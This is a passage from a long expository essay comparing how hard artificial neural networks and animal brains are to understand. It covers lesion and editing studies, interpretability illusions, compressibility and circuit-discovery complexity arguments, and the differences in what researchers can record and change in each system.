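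Her phrase about ignorance refers only to the algorithm, although it sounds like the strong version of the equal-opacity claim. In the same article she says that we can observe and alter far more in networks than in even the simplest animals, such as the worm *C. elegans*. She also asks people who think networks are too tangled to describe simply why they expect the brain to be any different.

In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) repeated the lesion experiment on a very small network that plays *Space Invaders*. The network clearly learned something, since it scored 337 on average against 148 for random moves, but it plays badly compared with a person, who scores about 1,650. They silenced each neuron in turn and then each connection. Silencing neuron 0, with all 11 of its connections, hardly affected the score, but cutting only its connection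 to itself did more damage than any other single lesion. A damaged part can evidently do more harm than a missing one, so silencing only whole neurons would have made neuron 0 look unimportant.

Their remedy was to silence parts in many combinations. Suppose units A and B can each do a job alone. Silencing either one changes nothing, so single lesions make both look unimportant. But if both are silenced and then restored one at a time, the first one restored raises performance from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing. Averaged over the two possible orders, each unit contributes one half. This average is the Shapley value, which economists devised to divide a joint result fairly among those who produced it. By this measure, neuron 0 was the most important in the network, and the researchers could trace its importance to the connection that loops back to it. The number of combinations doubles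 with each extra part, so they sampled 1,000 orders instead of trying them all.

In other tests the researchers knew the right answer because they had chosen what the network should compute. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a network trained to report two independent facts about a string of ones and zeros. One was easy to compute, needing only a weighted sum of the inputs, and the other was hard, like the "exactly one" rule that no single unit can compute. The network learned to report both perfectly, but in the layer just before the output, the easy fact accounted for over 50% of the variation in activity and the hard fact for only about 5%.

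Dimension reduction finds the patterns that account for most of the variation, so it would show a researcher the easy fact and largely hide the hard one. Comparisons between networks were misleading in the same way, because a network that computed both facts looked very similar to one that computed only the easy fact and very different from one that computed only the hard fact. Neuroscientists use such comparisons to judge whether a network works like a brain.

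Lampinen and colleagues can partly explain the imbalance. The network learns the easy fact first, and the gap narrows if the researchers train it on the hard fact first. Networks can also compute a hard fact in several ways, as the two small networks that both detect "exactly one" do. A researcher who knows this can watch for the bias. The tools mislead researchers about networks too, but these experiments also showed how, and a better method corrected the error about neuron 0.

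Prior knowledge can also help, as Jonas and Kording suspected. In *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026), researchers used a language model to guide a search for models of activity in a simulated zebrafish brain circuit whose wiring they knew. The search found models that predicted the test data very well but failed on new kinds of stimuli. When the researchers supplied information about the circuit's structure, the search could recover the mechanism.

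### When an intervention points to the wrong place

The essay on language models counted steering as a success for neuroscience's tools. Researchers also use steering to locate functions. If changing a few parts of a model makes its answers more truthful, those parts seem to be where the model represents truth. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, show how this inference can produce a localization illusion, in which an intervention seems to locate a function in parts that have no special role in it.

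Wang and Veitch worked with Alpaca-7B, a language model with 1,024 attention heads, components that pass information from earlier words to later ones. They tested it on questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. Earlier researchers had picked the 16 heads whose activity best distinguished true answers from false ones, and had made the model more truthful by adding a fixed pattern to the activity of each. Wang and Veitch repeated this, then tried the same kind of edit on randomly chosen sets of 16 heads. The random edits worked much less well and often had no noticeable effect, so truthfulness did seem to be located in the chosen heads.

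But the edits came from the same activity data used to choose the heads, so the other heads may have looked unimportant only because the edits there were poor. Wang and Veitch therefore used training to search for the best possible edit at each location. The best edits at the 16 chosen heads worked about as well as training the whole model to be truthful, but edits at 16 random heads often worked just as well. They then tried 24 randomly picked heads, one at a time. For five of them, editing that head alone matched training the whole model, and none of the five had been good at distinguishing true answers from false ones.

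*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) reports a similar result for facts stored in GPT-J, another language model. A method for inserting a false fact scored 99% on average when applied at layer 6, but also above 96% at every other layer except the last. A successful edit at one layer is therefore weak evidence that the model had stored the original fact there.

Wang and Veitch showed that a successful edit is weak evidence on its own that a function is located where the edit was made, because edits elsewhere may work just as well. The same doubt applies when a neuroscientist stimulates a few cells and an animal behaves as expected. Wang and Veitch did not show that functions are never localized, and the 16 chosen heads kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions.

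### When a summary fails on new data

An interpretability illusion arises when a simplified description of a network matches its behaviour on familiar data but not on new data. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues trained small networks on strings of brackets in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023). In a correct string such as ([]){}, every closing bracket matches the most recent bracket still open. The training strings had 20 kinds of bracket, nested up to ten deep.

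To match a closing bracket, the network has to find the right opening bracket earlier in the string. The researchers compressed the internal signals it uses for this search to four dimensions. On strings with familiar arrangements of brackets, the simplified network made the same prediction as the original nearly 100% of the time. On new arrangements, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified network often disagreed with it. A researcher who relied on the simplified network would have expected the original to fail where it succeeded. The simplified signals seem to keep coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth is odd or even, but lose finer details that the network needs for unfamiliar strings.

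The researchers found the same problem in larger networks trained to predict the next character of programs written in Java. One attention head seems to help the network repeat words from earlier in the program. Its simplified version agreed with the original on 75% of repeated words in Java, but on as few as 61% in languages the network was not trained on.

Friedman and colleagues compare this with the history of research on the retina. Early experimenters showed the eye simple bars and grids. Later experiments with more natural images revealed, among other things, cells that respond only when an object moves differently from its background. Experimenters could not have discovered this response using bars and grids, however many cells they recorded.

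The problem is becoming more important in AI because researchers increasingly study a simpler stand-in for a network that is too tangled to read. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that the stand-in may contain circuits the original lacks, even if the two networks produce the same outputs. Finding no circuit for deception in the stand-in does not show that the original has none. The survey suggests testing whether the stand-in's mechanisms correspond to causes of behaviour in the original, and training stand-ins to meet that standard.

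### A warning to both fields

The essay *Trading places* in The Transmitter uses these illusions to argue that neuroscientists and machine learning researchers trust their shared tools too much. It notes that neuroscientists increasingly try to predict brain activity, while machine learning researchers increasingly try to explain mechanisms. Prediction alone does not explain, and researchers have to intervene to find causes. L-DOPA, for example, relieves the symptoms of Parkinson's disease by raising dopamine, and it can also cause headaches. An algorithm might predict the relief from the headaches, but removing the headaches with a painkiller would not bring the symptoms back.

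However, the usual interventions can create localization illusions, and the usual summaries can create interpretability illusions. A complete account of a network's circuits might also require exponentially more interventions as the network grows. The essay therefore warns machine learning researchers not to expect too much from neuroscience's tools, and tells neuroscientists to have the same doubts about using them on brains. It says neuroscientists still use these tools largely because nobody has come up with anything better.

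These failures give both fields good reason to worry, but they show that the fields share weak methods, not that brains and artificial networks are equally opaque. If failure with these tools showed how opaque a system is, the 6502 would be more opaque than a language model. It is less opaque, because engineers designed the chip and understand it completely. Like Gao and Ganguli's observation about artificial networks, the failures support only the weak version of the claim.

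The argument from shared tools fails mainly because complete access allows better methods. Wang and Veitch exposed the localization illusion by calculating the best edit at randomly chosen heads. Friedman and colleagues exposed the interpretability illusion by running the original and simplified networks on the same unfamiliar strings. A neuroscientist who stimulates one part of a brain and sees the expected behaviour can rarely calculate the best stimulation for 24 other places and try each one, so if her first result was an illusion, she may take much longer to find out.

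## Whether a trained network can be described briefly at all

Complete access to a network helps researchers catch their mistakes, but it cannot give them a short description of the network if none exists. The same is true of better recordings of a brain. If learning always produced systems too complicated to summarise, nobody could fully understand a trained network or a brain, whatever tools they used. This is the best argument that networks and brains are equally opaque in principle.

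### Knowledge that resists summary

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, start from a contrast. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and students come to understand those lines in an ordinary course. After training, the same network has millions of weights, and nobody can say how it tells a cat from a dog except by pointing at them. Their argument has three steps:

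- To understand a system, people need a compact description of it.
- Skill in a complicated world takes a lot of information, and most of that information does not compress.
- A network with such skill therefore has no compact description, and neither does a brain that learned from the same world.

Lillicrap and Kording base the first step on experience. They write that a compact description lets people make variants of an idea and use them on new problems, and that they know of no other kind of description that has given people a meaningful understanding. They accept that someone may yet find a way to reason about systems that have no compact description.

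They illustrate the second step with two games. There are 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, yet a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody has found a similarly short set of rules for Go. If a game of Go lasts 800 moves, with about 100 reasonable choices at each, there are 100^800, or 10^1600, reasonable games. Advice that rules out half the games makes a real difference in tic-tac-toe, where 18 such halvings would leave a single game. Go would require more than 5,300. A few rules of thumb do help in Go, but any short list of them leaves out a lot of information about how to play better.

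However, a huge number of possibilities doesn't prove that no short rule exists. In Nim, two players take turns removing counters from heaps. The number of possible games grows without limit as the heaps get bigger, but a player can use simple arithmetic to win from any winning position. Lillicrap and Kording claim only that nobody *knows* a compact way to evaluate a position in Go.

Lillicrap and Kording have better evidence in what people know about ordinary things. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that they are red in a famous song. No principle links these facts, so people have to learn each one separately. A list of unrelated facts also can't be reliably compressed. Ten yes-or-no facts can combine in 1,024 ways, but nine binary digits can take only 512 values, so nine digits can't always record all ten facts. People know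 roughly 30,000 kinds of object. Even at 100 bytes each, about a line of text, that comes to three million bytes, or a book of more than a thousand pages. Lillicrap and Kording suspect that the real figure is much higher.

Attempts to shrink networks had given similar results by 2019. Researchers could not readily reduce networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and a person still could not make sense of the reduced networks.

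Lillicrap and Kording accept that short models can work where the relevant part of the world is simple, as with the reflex Robinson studied, which keeps the eyes steady when the head turns. Many neuroscientists hope to describe the rest of the brain in a similar way, just as physicists describe a gas by its temperature and pressure instead of following every atom. Lillicrap and Kording reply that the atoms in a gas are interchangeable and their past soon stops affecting them, whereas each brain cell may be unique and affected by events as far back as the animal's birth. They think a rough description of the brain might be useful for some predictions but could not do what the brain does, such as recognise a balloon.

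It is a lot to ask that an explanation let someone rebuild the network. A telephone directory doesn't compress well, because the numbers follow no pattern, but anyone can explain in a sentence how it is organised and how to look somebody up. Researchers might likewise find out how a network or a brain stores and retrieves facts without being able to list the facts. They would then have a compact account of how it works.

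### Why the argument does not make them equal

Lillicrap and Kording expect neither networks nor brains to have a short description, but they don't treat the two as equally opaque. They write that understanding a network trained on ImageNet is "arbitrarily easier than understanding a human brain", because researchers have all the information about the network and can run any experiment they want.

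These statements are consistent because Lillicrap and Kording treat the third step of their argument as a conjecture. They think it may eventually be possible to understand a trained image network, but that it may also be impossible, and they suggest that researchers look for a way to prove that it is impossible. A network or a brain has a short description only if it is compressible, and access affects how easily researchers can find that description. If both have short descriptions, researchers will probably find the network's first.

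Their argument also implies that some systems need longer descriptions than others, because the length of the shortest description depends on how much a system has learned. They expect a system with a broad range of human abilities to be less compressible than one that only plays Go or only classifies pictures. A human brain should therefore need a longer description than an image network. By the same reasoning, a language model trained on far more text than anyone could read might in some respects need a longer description than a brain. The argument doesn't imply that a brain and a network need equally long descriptions unless they have learned equally much.

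Lillicrap and Kording mention features that might make brains *easier* to understand than artificial networks, such as a strong division into modules, roughly linear behaviour, or a lot of noise. This possibility fits poorly with their statement that there is "no doubt" that image networks are easier, but it is another reason to expect a difference between the two.

As a remedy, Lillicrap and Kording propose that neuroscientists study how the brain "learns to work", through its learning rules (how experience changes connections), its architecture (how the parts are arranged before learning) and its objectives (what learning improves). For AlphaGo, the program that beat Go champions, the equivalents fit into a few equations and recipes. They hope that brains have compact rules too, because the human genome contains at most about 6 billion binary digits, many of them redundant, and only some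 20,000 genes.

For brains, this is still a hope, because neuroscientists have yet to discover the brain's learning rules, whereas people wrote those of artificial networks. If understanding a system means knowing how it learns, we understand artificial networks much better than brains today, and the strong version of the equal-opacity claim is false. But while knowing how a network learns helps an engineer build a better one, it doesn't explain why a particular network rejected someone's loan application.

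### Computations without a shortcut

Lillicrap and Kording attribute the difficulty of describing a trained network briefly to the complexity of the world. Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software developer, argues in *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024) that a trained system may have no simple explanation even when its task is simple. He has long studied what he calls computational irreducibility. A process is computationally irreducible if the only way to find out what it will do is to run it step by step.

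Wolfram tested this idea on systems much simpler than ordinary networks. One is a grid of black and white cells in which each row determines the next. At every position, one of two simple rules sets the new cell's colour based on the cells above it. The task was to choose the rules so that a pattern starting from one black cell would die out after exactly 50 steps. Wolfram's program switched the rule at one randomly chosen position at a time and kept the change unless it made the result worse. It easily found arrangements that worked, but most of them produced complicated patterns with no recognisable mechanism. A person can solve the problem by putting a single copy of the second rule in the right place, but the program normally didn't find that solution.

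Training therefore may not find a short solution to a task, even when one exists. Wolfram compares a trained system to a wall built by fitting together whatever stones were lying around. The wall has its particular pattern because those were the stones available. He concludes that we can't expect a "general narrative explanation" of what a machine learning system does, and thinks the same is probably true in neuroscience.

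An irreducible process would fail the test of understanding that Gao and Ganguli borrowed from physics, since nobody could say anything about its results without running it. But Wolfram hasn't proved that large trained networks are irreducible. He mostly relies on how complicated his small systems look, and people can overlook a simple rule behind a complicated pattern. He also accepts that every irreducible system contains "pockets" of reducibility, where short laws hold, and he leaves open whether the pockets in trained networks cover anything people want to know. His case about brains is even weaker, because it relies on an analogy between training and biological evolution, and he didn't study any brains.

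*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) proposes the opposite conjecture, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. It holds that people can understand the algorithms networks learn when those algorithms generalise, meaning that they work on new cases as well as on the training examples. This conflicts with Wolfram's view but not necessarily with Lillicrap and Kording's, since a network might use a simple algorithm to retrieve thousands of unrelated facts about balloons. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), a work on vision models, leaves open whether networks are complex or have a simplicity that nobody has discovered yet. Nobody has settled this question for large networks, let alone for brains.

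### What it costs to find a circuit

Even if a short explanation exists, it might take too long to find. Researchers often look for a circuit, a small group of units that together carry out a computation. The obvious way to find the smallest circuit is to test every subset of units. Each unit can be silenced or left active, so testing a system of n units takes 2^n interventions. For 20 units, that is about a million interventions, or 12 days at one per second. For 302 units, the number of neurons in the worm *C. elegans*, it is about 8×10^90, far more than the estimated number of atoms in the observable universe.

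Speed hardly helps with this method. A computer that tests a million subsets a second could test every subset of 40 units in the time an experimenter testing one a second takes to do the same for 20. If no method were better than trying every subset, complete access to a network would therefore be much less useful than it seems.

But many problems with a huge number of possible answers have fast solutions. A navigation program finds the shortest route between two towns without trying every route. Ramaswamy (2019), in *An Algorithmic Barrier to Neural Circuit Understanding*, asked whether there is a similarly fast way to find circuits in a brain. He imagined an experimenter who had an animal's complete connectome and could record every neuron and silence or stimulate any group of them. After each experiment, the experimenter learns whether the animal still performed a certain behaviour.

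Ramaswamy posed six questions that he thinks anyone with a comprehensive understanding should be able to answer quickly. One requires finding the smallest group of neurons that can produce the behaviour when all the others are silent. Another requires finding a group of a given size that is sure to stop the behaviour when every neuron in it is silenced, but not when any one of them is left active.

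A small example shows why such questions can be difficult. Suppose an animal can perform a behaviour if neurons A and B both work, or if neuron C works. An experimenter who silences C first will see no change and exclude it from the circuit. She will then find that A and B are both necessary and end up with a circuit of two neurons, although C alone would have been enough. In a large system, a few early choices like this can produce a circuit much larger than the smallest one.

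Silencing a second unit can also undo the damage from silencing the first. In the first small network described earlier, silencing h2 makes the output wrong when both inputs are on, but silencing h1 as well makes it right again.

Ramaswamy proved that his questions are at least as hard as a family of problems for which nobody has found a fast general method. He showed how to turn any case of one of these problems into an imaginary neural circuit, so that a fast general method for answering the question about circuits would also solve the original problem. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, which they write as P ≠ NP. From this, Ramaswamy concludes that the number of experiments must in general grow exponentially with the number of neurons. But P ≠ NP only rules out methods whose running time grows as a fixed power of the number of neurons, such as n² or n³, and exponential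 growth requires a stronger assumption. The result would apply even to a perfect simulation of the brain that researchers could alter at will.

Adolfi and van Rooij (2023), in *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, likewise argue that finding circuits in a brain would remain hard even without the many practical obstacles, and that approximation doesn't remove the difficulty.

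### The same search in artificial networks

Results about imaginary brain circuits don't automatically apply to artificial networks, which have a more specific structure. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, therefore studied multi-layer perceptrons, which are networks in which each layer of units feeds the next and which language models contain as components. Whoever searches for the circuit has all the weights, so the results don't depend on secrecy or missing measurements.

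| What the researcher wants to find | Worst-case difficulty |
|---|---|
| A small set of units that alone gives the network's output for one input | Hard |
| A small set of units that alone gives the network's output for every possible input | Harder still |
| A small set of units whose silencing changes the output for one input | Hard |
| Units that respond strongly to one given set of inputs but not to another | Easy |
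| A set of units of any size that alone gives the output for one input, plus one unit the set cannot lose | Easy |

"Hard" here means that, assuming P ≠ NP, no method solves every case in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the network's size. The problem is still hard for networks with few layers.

A set of units that has to work for every possible input is harder to find partly because it's harder to check. A researcher can check a circuit for one input by running it and comparing its output with the whole network's, but to check it for every input, she may have to consider an enormous number of cases. Adolfi and colleagues think this helps explain the interpretability illusions that Friedman and colleagues found.

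Adolfi and colleagues show that, for several of the hard questions, settling for a circuit that is nearly as small as possible doesn't help in the worst case. Under standard assumptions, no fast method can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of units of the smallest, and no reasonably fast method can get as close to the smallest size as a researcher likes, in percentage terms. They also rule out fast methods that are allowed occasional mistakes.

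The task is easier if the goal is only to find some circuit that works and one unit without which it fails, as in the last row of the table. Ramaswamy had suggested the same compromise for brains, and estimated that it would take about 40 experiments in a brain with a hundred billion neurons. The number is small because each experiment can halve the search. The experimenter lists the neurons and silences the first half, then silences more of the list if the behaviour survives, or less if it fails. Provided that silencing every neuron stops the behaviour, there must be a point where silencing one more makes the difference, and halving the range about 37 times will find it. The neurons still active just before that point form a circuit that works, although it may include billions of neurons that contribute nothing.

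### Whether the worst case is the usual case

These proofs show that no fast method works for *every* network or brain, but they leave open whether any trained network or living brain is among the hard cases. Other problems in the same family are often manageable in practice. For example, programs that check whether a long list of logical conditions can all be true together work reasonably well on many real examples. Adolfi and colleagues point out that researchers can translate some of the hard questions about circuits into this form and use the same programs.

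They also accept that trained networks could have a structure that makes circuits easy to find, although they think the evidence so far is against it. Ramaswamy notes that the circuits his proof relies on look rather simple, and he expects circuits that do more complicated things to be at least as hard to find. This is a reason for concern but not a proof, because a complicated system can still have a helpful structure. The essay in The Transmitter goes too far in concluding from such results that the barriers to understanding circuits are "insurmountable".

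Understanding a system also may not require answering these questions. The engineers who designed the 6502 chip understood it, but they probably couldn't have named the smallest set of transistors that would still start *Donkey Kong*. Seung explained how neurons hold the eyes still without identifying the smallest group that could do it. Finding a circuit is only part of an explanation, since a researcher still has to work out what the circuit computes.

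The worst-case limits apply to both brains and artificial networks, but this doesn't make them equally hard to understand. One problem in the hard family can take a day to solve while another takes longer than the age of the universe. The time depends on the size and structure of the particular system, which the proofs don't measure for real brains or networks.

Ramaswamy's article describes another limit, which applies only to animals. Most animals of interest have more neurons than seconds in their lives. A person who reaches 80 lives for about 2.5 billion seconds but has a hundred billion neurons, so even one experiment per second from birth to death would allow only one experiment for every 40 neurons. An artificial network doesn't age, and researchers can test many copies of it at once. This helps a lot with any method that needs, say, ten experiments per unit, though it doesn't overcome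 exponential growth.

### When more than one explanation fits

To explain how a system does something, researchers need to say which parts do it and which algorithm those parts follow. Each question may have more than one correct answer, so they may find several explanations.

In the animal with neurons A, B and C, the question of which neurons are enough for the behaviour has two correct answers. Real brains may be like this too. Ramaswamy cites studies in which animals performed a movement task without the motor cortex, and detected objects with their whiskers without the barrel cortex, which processes signals from the whiskers. Researchers had thought these regions were crucial.

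More than one account of the algorithm can also be correct. We could say that the first small network uses h1 and h2 to count the inputs that are on, and outputs whether the count is odd. We could also say that h1 holds the larger input, h2 holds the smaller, and the output is the difference between them. Both accounts give the right values for h1, h2 and the output in all four cases, and both correctly predict what happens if someone silences either hidden unit. For a network with three inputs, all of them on, the two accounts would give different outputs, since three is odd but the difference between the largest and smallest inputs is zero. This network has only two inputs, so no experiment on it can distinguish between them.

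*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) presents an algorithm that estimates whether two networks share the same explanation, without first explaining either one, and applies it to toy models and trained language models. If such tests prove reliable, researchers who understood one network could find out whether their explanation also applied to another. Neuroscientists have a similar problem, because animals of the same species are thought to differ in their neural circuits.

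Both networks and brains can therefore have several correct explanations, even when we have full access to them. But this doesn't make either system opaque. Someone who knows that the small network can be read as counting or as comparing understands it better than someone who knows only one reading.

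## What researchers can see and change in artificial networks and in brains

The limits on finding a short description apply to brains and artificial networks alike, so people who think networks are easier to understand usually appeal to access, meaning what an investigator can record, alter and repeat in a system. In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (March 2021), Olah lists six advantages in access that he has over a neuroscientist, though he admits that he knows little about neuroscience. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives a more recent account of what neuroscientists can do. It surveys progress towards copying brains in software, which requires recording a brain's activity, mapping its wiring and building a working model.

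### Recording the parts

Olah's first advantage is that he can record every unit's response to any number of inputs. Researchers often have the responses of all the units in a network to millions of pictures. If Olah needs more data, he can record the same units again, and they will not have changed.

According to Zanichelli and colleagues, nobody has yet recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once, cell by cell. The largest recordings come from calcium imaging, in which a microscope films neurons that have been genetically altered to glow more brightly when they are active. Researchers can film about a million neurons in a mouse's cortex this way, or about 1% of the neurons in its brain. But they often take only 1 to 30 pictures a second, too few to detect individual pulses in many kinds of neuron. Electrodes time pulses to the millisecond, but typically in only hundreds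 or a few thousand neurons. Recordings last minutes or hours, and most set-ups hold the animal's head still.

By September 2025, recording and mapping had reached very different stages in different species.

| Animal | Neurons recorded at once | Wiring mapped |
|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | About half of some 300 | Whole nervous system, about ten datasets |
| Zebrafish larva | About 80% of the brain | Whole brain photographed, tracing under way |
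| Fruit fly | Tens of thousands | Whole brain of a female; whole brain and nerve cord of a male |
| Mouse | About a million | One cubic millimetre of visual cortex, 0.2% of the brain |
| Human | Small areas, in patients only | One cubic millimetre of cortex, less than a millionth of the brain |

Zanichelli and colleagues compare recordings by multiplying the number of neurons by the number of readings per second, counting at most 200 readings a second for each neuron. By this measure, recordings have improved about a hundredfold since 2008, but even in the worm they are still far from complete. A complete recording of the worm's roughly 300 neurons would give 60,000 readings a second. In a 2023 experiment, Atanas and colleagues filmed about 150 neurons in the heads of freely moving worms 1.7 times a second, which gives about 255 readings a second, or less than half a percent of the maximum.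 This slightly exaggerates the shortfall, since few of the worm's neurons seem to fire fast pulses. But each session lasted only 16 minutes and produced about 1,600 pictures of each worm's activity.

Zanichelli and colleagues expect physical limits to keep whole-brain recording in mammals extremely difficult for the foreseeable future. Mapping the brain's wiring has better prospects because researchers work with dead tissue, which they can slice and photograph for as long as they need.

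### Wiring without weights

To make a connectome, researchers preserve a brain with chemicals, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software traces the neurons from one slice to the next, and people correct its mistakes. The cost has fallen from an estimated $16,500 per neuron for the original worm connectome to about $100 in recent zebrafish projects. At that rate, mapping the roughly 100 million neurons of a mouse brain would cost $10 billion. The photographs would fill about an exabyte, or a billion gigabytes, whereas an artificial network with a billion weights fits into about four gigabytes.

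Much of the work on mammals is also unfinished. The cubic millimetre of mouse cortex contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Software detected the synapses, and people have checked only a small fraction of the neurons. In the human sample, people have fully checked 104 of about 16,000 cells.

Olah's second advantage is that he has the weights as well as the wiring. A connectome shows that one neuron connects to another, but not how strongly, or whether it makes the other more or less likely to fire. Zanichelli and colleagues explain that these properties depend on molecules that electron microscopes reveal very little about, such as the chemicals a synapse releases and the receptors that detect them.

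The two small networks that detect "exactly one" have the same wiring, since each input connects to both hidden units and both hidden units connect to the output. They work differently because their weights and thresholds differ. If we change the weight from h2 to the output in the first network from −1 to 1, the wiring stays the same, but the output now fires whenever *at least one* input is on. A wiring diagram alone is therefore not enough to tell these three networks apart.

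Researchers can partly fill the gap. In 2019, Cook and colleagues estimated the strength of the worm's synapses by counting how many slices each one spanned. A larger synapse is probably stronger, though its size doesn't show whether it excites or inhibits. Researchers can also build a connectome-constrained model, which takes its connections from the map, and either infer the missing values or fit them to recordings.

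Some of these models have made good predictions. Zanichelli and colleagues report that models of the whole fruit fly brain have correctly predicted how neurons respond and what some circuits do in feeding and grooming. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* cites Janne Lappalainen and colleagues (2023), who reported that networks constrained by the fly's connectome predicted responses across its visual system, down to single neurons. In zebrafish, early simulations accurately predicted the activity of the neurons that hold the eyes still. Robinson and Seung worked on this problem in the 1990s, when Robinson thought the technology to study the real cells did not exist.

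A wiring map can reveal a lot about a circuit, at least when researchers already know fairly well what the circuit does. But recordings often can't determine the values missing from the map, because several sets of values fit the same activity. Zanichelli and colleagues think researchers will also need to switch neurons on and off and measure the effects. They regard the general problem of inferring a circuit's function from its structure as unsolved.

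### How many different parts there are

The third advantage applies to networks that reuse their weights. In the usual design for image recognition, a layer detects the same pattern in every part of the picture. If it covers a grid of 112 by 112 positions, 12,544 units share one set of weights, so a researcher only has to understand one of them to understand the rest.

Olah estimates that this reduces the number of distinct units in the early layers of networks trained on ImageNet by 10,000 times or more. He notes that V1, the first area of the human cortex to process visual input, has about 150 million neurons. Even with a generous definition of "early", the early layers of InceptionV1, an image network he has studied closely, have only about 1,000 distinct units, few enough for researchers to study every one.

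The comparison is slightly uneven because it counts every neuron in V1 but each group of identical units only once. If each of the 1,000 units has 10,000 copies, the network has about 10 million units, and V1 has only 15 times as many neurons. Visual cortex also has many cells that respond to similar edges in different places, but each has its own synapses, so a neuroscientist can't assume that what she learned about one is true of another.

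The advantage is much smaller for language models. They apply the same units to every word of a text, but large ones have millions of distinct units. If a researcher spent an hour on each unit, 1,000 units would take about half a working year, and two million would take about a thousand working years. Studying every unit therefore requires automating most of the work.

### Making inputs and changing parts

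Researchers can't easily tell what a unit detects from the pictures that excite it. A unit that responds to photographs of dogs might be detecting a whole head, an ear, the way fur parts, or something in the background that often appears with dogs. It might also be detecting something researchers haven't thought of.

Olah's fourth advantage is a technique that helps with this, called feature visualisation. A program starts with an image of random noise and repeatedly adjusts it to make the unit more active, so whatever appears in the result is there because it activated the unit. If the result shows a complete dog's head, with the eyes and ears in the right places, the unit probably detects heads. If it shows only an eye, the unit probably mainly detects eyes.

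This works because a computer can calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect the unit. Researchers can't make that calculation for a living neuron, so some have trained an artificial network to predict a neuron's responses and then optimised pictures for the network. Olah is not sure that this identifies causes equally well, because a picture might contain details that affect the network but not the neuron.

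Even in artificial networks, the technique does not always give a clear answer. In one image network described in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (Barrett, Morcos and Macke, 2019), units in the early layers respond most strongly to edges, and those in the last layer to images that resemble objects. The images that most strongly activate units in the layers between cannot always be described in words.

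The fifth advantage is that researchers can silence any unit in a network, hold it at a chosen activation or alter a single weight. By silencing units, they have removed trees and windows from the pictures that a network generates, and stopped a game-playing program from detecting one kind of enemy without harming its other skills. The nearest equivalent in neuroscience is optogenetics, which makes neurons sensitive to light so that researchers can switch them on or off. Olah calls this a major advance for neuroscience, but it acts on neurons, whereas in an artificial network he can also edit the connections between units.

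An experiment described by Barrett and colleagues, two of whom worked on it, shows what such control makes possible. Neuroscientists have traditionally concentrated on cells with a clear preference, such as those that fire for a particular object. The experimenters measured how strongly each unit in an image network preferred one kind of picture, then silenced units and measured how much accuracy fell. The strength of a unit's preference had almost no relationship to the fall in accuracy, and a unit with no obvious preference was just as likely to matter as one with a clear preference. A later analysis used accuracy on the kind of picture most affected, instead of overall accuracy, and found a weak relationship. Some units with clear preferences were crucial for recognizing their preferred kind of picture, but many were unimportant.

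The experimenters also trained some networks on correctly labelled pictures and others on pictures with random labels, which a network can only memorise. The networks trained on random labels lost accuracy faster as the experimenters removed units. To repeat this with animals, a neuroscientist would have to control what each animal learned and silence its cells one by one while recording the rest.

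Barrett and colleagues mention two kinds of access that Olah doesn't list. Researchers know a network's whole history, including every example it was trained on and the procedure that set its weights. They can also usually calculate its gradients, which show how a small change in each weight would affect the output. For a network with 60 million weights, measuring these effects by changing one weight at a time would take 60 million runs. A single calculation that works backwards from the output finds them all with roughly as much computation as a few runs.

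### Studying the same specimen

Olah's sixth advantage is that researchers in different places can study the same network. He and his collaborators all know, for example, that unit 4c:447 in InceptionV1 detects cars. Once people understand a unit, others can use that knowledge to study the units connected to it. Neuroscientists can't share an interesting neuron in this way, and they soon lose access to it themselves because probes have to come out, animals die, and neurons change over time. Olah also considers it a bonus that he never has to weigh an animal's suffering against the value of an experiment.

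The worm is a partial exception. Since 2021, researchers have been able to give its neurons coloured labels, so that different laboratories can identify the same neuron in different worms. But Zanichelli and colleagues report that 40 to 50% of synaptic connections can differ even between worms of the same sex and age.

Outsiders also lose several of Olah's advantages when a company keeps a network's weights private. They can send inputs and read outputs, like Ashby's engineer with the sealed box, but they can't record units, silence them or calculate gradients. If the company withdraws or replaces the network, they may lose even that limited access. The network is no harder to understand in principle, but most people who might study it can't use the tools that make it easier to understand.

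### What the worm shows about access

*C. elegans* seems to be a good test of whether access is enough. The worm has only 302 neurons by the usual count, and White and colleagues published its wiring in 1986, after about 15 years of work. They listed about 5,000 chemical synapses, 600 direct electrical links between neurons and 2,000 connections to muscles. Their map combined data from three adult hermaphrodites, a larva and a male.

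Nearly forty years later, researchers could simulate only a little of what the worm does. OpenWorm, which began in 2011, produced a model that can crawl. In the version its developers described in 2018, the simulated neurons sent signals to the body but received no sensory feedback. BAAIWorm, a more detailed model from 2024, includes feedback from a simulated body with 96 muscles and reproduces the worm's zigzag path along a chemical trail. It simulates 136 of the worm's neurons. Its developers checked five of these against electrical recordings from real cells and estimated the properties of the rest by grouping neurons with similar functions. Neither model covers the worm's full range of behaviour, which includes learning.

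Simeon and colleagues tried to predict the worm's neural activity without modelling its biology. They trained artificial networks on recordings from 284 worms, and the networks could predict up to about 20 seconds ahead. The researchers estimated that they would need recordings from around 8,400 worms to predict about two minutes ahead.

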